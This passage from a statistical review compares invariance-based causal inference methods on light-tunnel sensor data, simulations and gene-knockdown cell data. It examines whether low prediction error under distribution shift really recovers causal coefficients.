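In a simulation, the researcher chooses the equations. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2025) built a more demanding test called the causal chambers. These are computer-controlled physical devices whose causal structure is known from how they were built. One is a light tunnel with a coloured lamp, several small LEDs, two rotating polarisers and sensors for infrared and visible light. The computer can change any of the controls, and each kind of change creates a new environment.

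Berarducci and colleagues used the tunnel to test their version of causal regularisation. The outcome was the infrared reading at the second sensor. It has five direct causes: the lamp's red, green and blue settings and the brightness of the two LEDs beside the sensor. The other 12 covariates, such as the polariser angles and the readings of other sensors, are not causes.

There were 53 environments with 1,000 observations each. Berarducci and colleagues fitted their method to each of the 1,378 possible pairs, using three spline terms per covariate to allow for curved relationships. They counted a covariate as a detected cause if its three coefficients were jointly significant at the 5% level. The score therefore measures whether the method found the right causes, but not whether it estimated their effect sizes correctly.

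Cross-validation chose no regularisation for 521 pairs, which makes the method identical to least squares. The results for the other 857 pairs were:

| Average over 857 pairs | Least squares | Causal regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| True causes detected, out of 5 | 3.23 | 3.19 |
| Share of non-causes correctly left out | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of detected covariates that are causes | 44.0% | 47.5% |

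Causal regularisation wrongly detected slightly fewer of the 12 non-causes than the baseline did, about 3.8 compared with 4.3, but found no more of the true causes. Both methods did poorly. They missed almost two of the five causes on average, and more than half of the covariates they detected were not causes.

The baseline marked far more non-causes as significant than expected. The sensor reading has no effects among the covariates, so least squares should not have the bias that the symptom score causes in the running example. With a correct model and accurate tests, about 0.6 of the 12 non-causes would appear significant by chance. The excess suggests that the spline model was wrong. The other sensors respond to the same lamp, so their readings may have been proxies for interactions or curvature that the splines missed.

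Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the reduction in false detections. This overstates the evidence, because the 857 pairs come from only 53 environments and each environment appears in many pairs. A better estimate of the uncertainty would treat the environments, not the pairs, as the independent units.

The choice of outcome also limits the experiment, because an outcome whose own effects were measured would have been a harder test of whether the method can distinguish causes from effects.

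Zhang and colleagues used the same tunnel with a different sensor. Their outcome was the third sensor's infrared reading, which depends causally on the three colour settings and the angles of the two polarisers. There were 11 covariates. They began with an undisturbed environment, added others in random order up to a total of ten, and repeated this 100 times.

They scored each method by its F1 score, which is high only when a method finds most of the causes and includes few other covariates. With more environments, their estimator had the highest score. EILLS scored almost as high but selected many more covariates that weren't causes. Their test for individual causes was more cautious. It selected fewer false causes but scored lower than either method, though still higher than ICP, causal Dantzig and Bayesian invariant prediction.

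FAIR, the method that trains neural networks against each other, found none of the causes, even after 10,000 training steps and more than 1,000 seconds. It should have had an advantage here, because the polariser angles have curved effects. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the optimisation failed, and FAIR's guarantee doesn't cover that case.

The tunnel experiments show that invariance methods can find some real causes in a physical system, and that the best of them exclude non-causes better than other methods do. Neither experiment tests whether a method recovers the size of a direct effect, which is what the theory of NegDRO and causal Dantzig guarantees.

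### When the two measures disagree

Yang and colleagues measured both causal recovery and prediction error in simulations of their synthetic-environment method, so their results show how closely the two are related.

The two measures agree in the linear simulation described in the previous section, where the true coefficients are (2, 0). Yang and colleagues trained on 2,000 observations and then changed how Y affects the second covariate:

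| Mean squared error | Least squares | Synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.86 | 4.01 |
| Effect of Y reverses sign | 9.17 | 4.03 |
| Effect of Y doubles, with three times the noise | 8.93 | 4.02 |
| Effect of Y reverses sign and doubles | 13.86 | 4.01 |

The noise of Y has a variance of 4.01, so the penalised rule predicts almost exactly as well as the true causal rule in every row. It is less accurate than least squares when nothing changes, as the theory implies.

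A second version added an anchor variable that shifts the effect of Y by up to 0.3. Yang and colleagues compared several methods by their worst error over the three changes and by their distance from the true coefficients:

| Method | Worst mean squared error | Distance from (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 13.85 | 0.856 |
| DRIG | 12.68 | 0.802 |
| Anchor regression | 6.56 | 0.370 |
| Synthetic environments, without the anchor | 4.22 | 0.053 |
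| Synthetic environments, separately for each anchor value | 4.11 | 0.035 |

The ranking is the same on both measures, but the simulation contains very little of the variation that DRIG and anchor regression use. The anchor adds a variance of only 0.06 to a covariate whose own noise has a variance of about 2.26. The noise is also strongly non-Gaussian, which only the synthetic-environment method needs. Yang and colleagues chose each method's settings by its error on the test data, so the table shows the best each method could do rather than what an analyst would get.

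In a third simulation the two measures come apart. The causal function is curved, both covariates mix information about the cause of Y with information about its effect, and the prediction rule is a neural network. The table shows averages over 50 repetitions for different sizes of the penalty λ:

| λ | Distance from the causal function | Error with no change | Worst error over three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
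| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 3.34 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 4.08 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 1.07 | 3.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 1.46 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 1.67 | 2.64 |

The rule with the lowest worst-case error, at λ = 5,000, is almost as far from the causal function as the rule from ordinary training. At λ = 10,000, the rule is further from the causal function than the ordinary one, but its worst-case error is about half as large. An analyst who chose λ by worst-case error would get a more robust rule but learn little about the causal function.

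The causal function has an error of about 1 under all the changes, so the method would still achieve the smallest worst-case error if it could find that function. But among imperfect rules, one with a smaller worst-case error isn't reliably closer to the causal function. Yang and colleagues suggest that at large λ, the method may favour chance reductions in the penalty over fit. The neural network's approximation and training may also contribute.

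### Gene-knockdown data

The most common real dataset in this literature comes from Replogle and colleagues (2022), who measured gene activity in single human retinal cells (RPE1 cells). In each experiment they suppressed one gene (a knockdown), and they also measured control cells with no gene suppressed. Each of the hundreds of knockdowns provides a separate environment, but nobody knows the true coefficients that link the genes.

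Shen and colleagues, who developed DRIG, set up the prediction task that Yang and colleagues later used. The task is to predict the activity of one gene, EIF1, from that of nine others. The training data consist of 11,485 control cells and 1,865 cells from ten knockdowns, one for each of these genes. The test data come from 50 knockdowns of other genes, chosen because a least-squares model fitted to the control cells makes its worst predictions on them.

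Yang and colleagues varied the number of knockdowns in the training data, using about 5,000 cells each time. The table shows the largest mean squared error over the 50 test environments, averaged over 20 random draws of the training data:

| Knockdowns in training | Pooled least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Synthetic environments | DRIG with synthetic environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
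| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 7 | 0.887 | 0.776 | 0.662 | 0.729 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

DRIG improves greatly with more knockdowns, as we would expect of a method that learns from differences between environments. The synthetic-environment method does well with no knockdowns and hardly improves with more, so its advantage probably doesn't come from comparing them. The combination has the lowest error in every row where it is available.

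These figures are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues again chose each method's settings by its error in the test environments. When the training data contained no knockdowns, the best λ in every draw was the largest they tried, and they have no way to choose λ from the control cells alone. The test environments are also the ones where least squares does worst, so it is easier for any alternative to look good.

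Berarducci and colleagues used the same cells without selecting the hardest environments. They trained on the control cells and 1,120 cells pooled from four knockdowns, and tested on 417 other knockdowns. Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of the test knockdowns, although most differences were small. Causal regularisation had larger gains in a few environments.

With only 100 cells from each training environment, the result reversed, and least squares was better in 23% of the test environments. If the method's main advantage were removing causal bias, that advantage should become clearer as the sample grows, because more data reduce sampling error but not the bias of least squares. The gain in small samples may instead come mostly from regularisation, which makes the estimate less sensitive to chance.

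The theoretical guarantee covers fewer than half of these test environments. By Berarducci and colleagues' approximate classification, 121 of the 417 are no more extreme than the pooled training data allow, and another 77 fall within the larger class that the chosen penalty protects against. The remaining 219 lie outside that class, and some of the largest improvements were among them. This is encouraging, but the theorem does not predict it.

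#### Why low error does not verify a coefficient

The gene data support the claim that some of these methods predict better under large disturbances. They don't show that the coefficients are causal, and there are specific reasons in this dataset to doubt that they are.

One of the ten training knockdowns in Yang and colleagues' study suppresses EIF1, the outcome itself. DRIG's robustness theorem allows interventions on the outcome, but the causal conclusion assumes there are none. With such an intervention, the best robust rule may use effects of the outcome as predictors, as in the earlier example where the noise of Y grew along with the disturbances. Leaving that knockdown out would make a causal reading more plausible but would not be enough to establish it.

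The test knockdowns suppress genes outside the group of ten, and some of those genes may affect EIF1 through routes that the nine covariates don't capture. Such a knockdown acts as an intervention on a hidden variable. In the anchor regression example with a hidden variable, the causal coefficient predicted worse than least squares under this kind of shift. The true causal coefficients might therefore have a higher worst-case error here than DRIG's.

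The same limitation applies to the intensive-care data on which Shen and colleagues tested DRIG. A hospital can check how well a rule predicts heart rates in a new group of patients, but it can't tell from the prediction error what would happen to a patient's heart rate if a doctor changed one of the measurements.

A simulation by Berarducci and colleagues shows how far a robust coefficient can be from any causal effect. In the first environment, X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂, so X₂ has no effect on Y. In the second, both covariates raise Y, along a curve that levels off. The environments share no common causal coefficient, but as the penalty grows, the estimates settle at 1.27 for X₁ and −0.19 for X₂. The negative coefficient on X₂ matches neither environment, but an analyst might still find the estimates reassuring because they hardly move once the penalty is moderately large.
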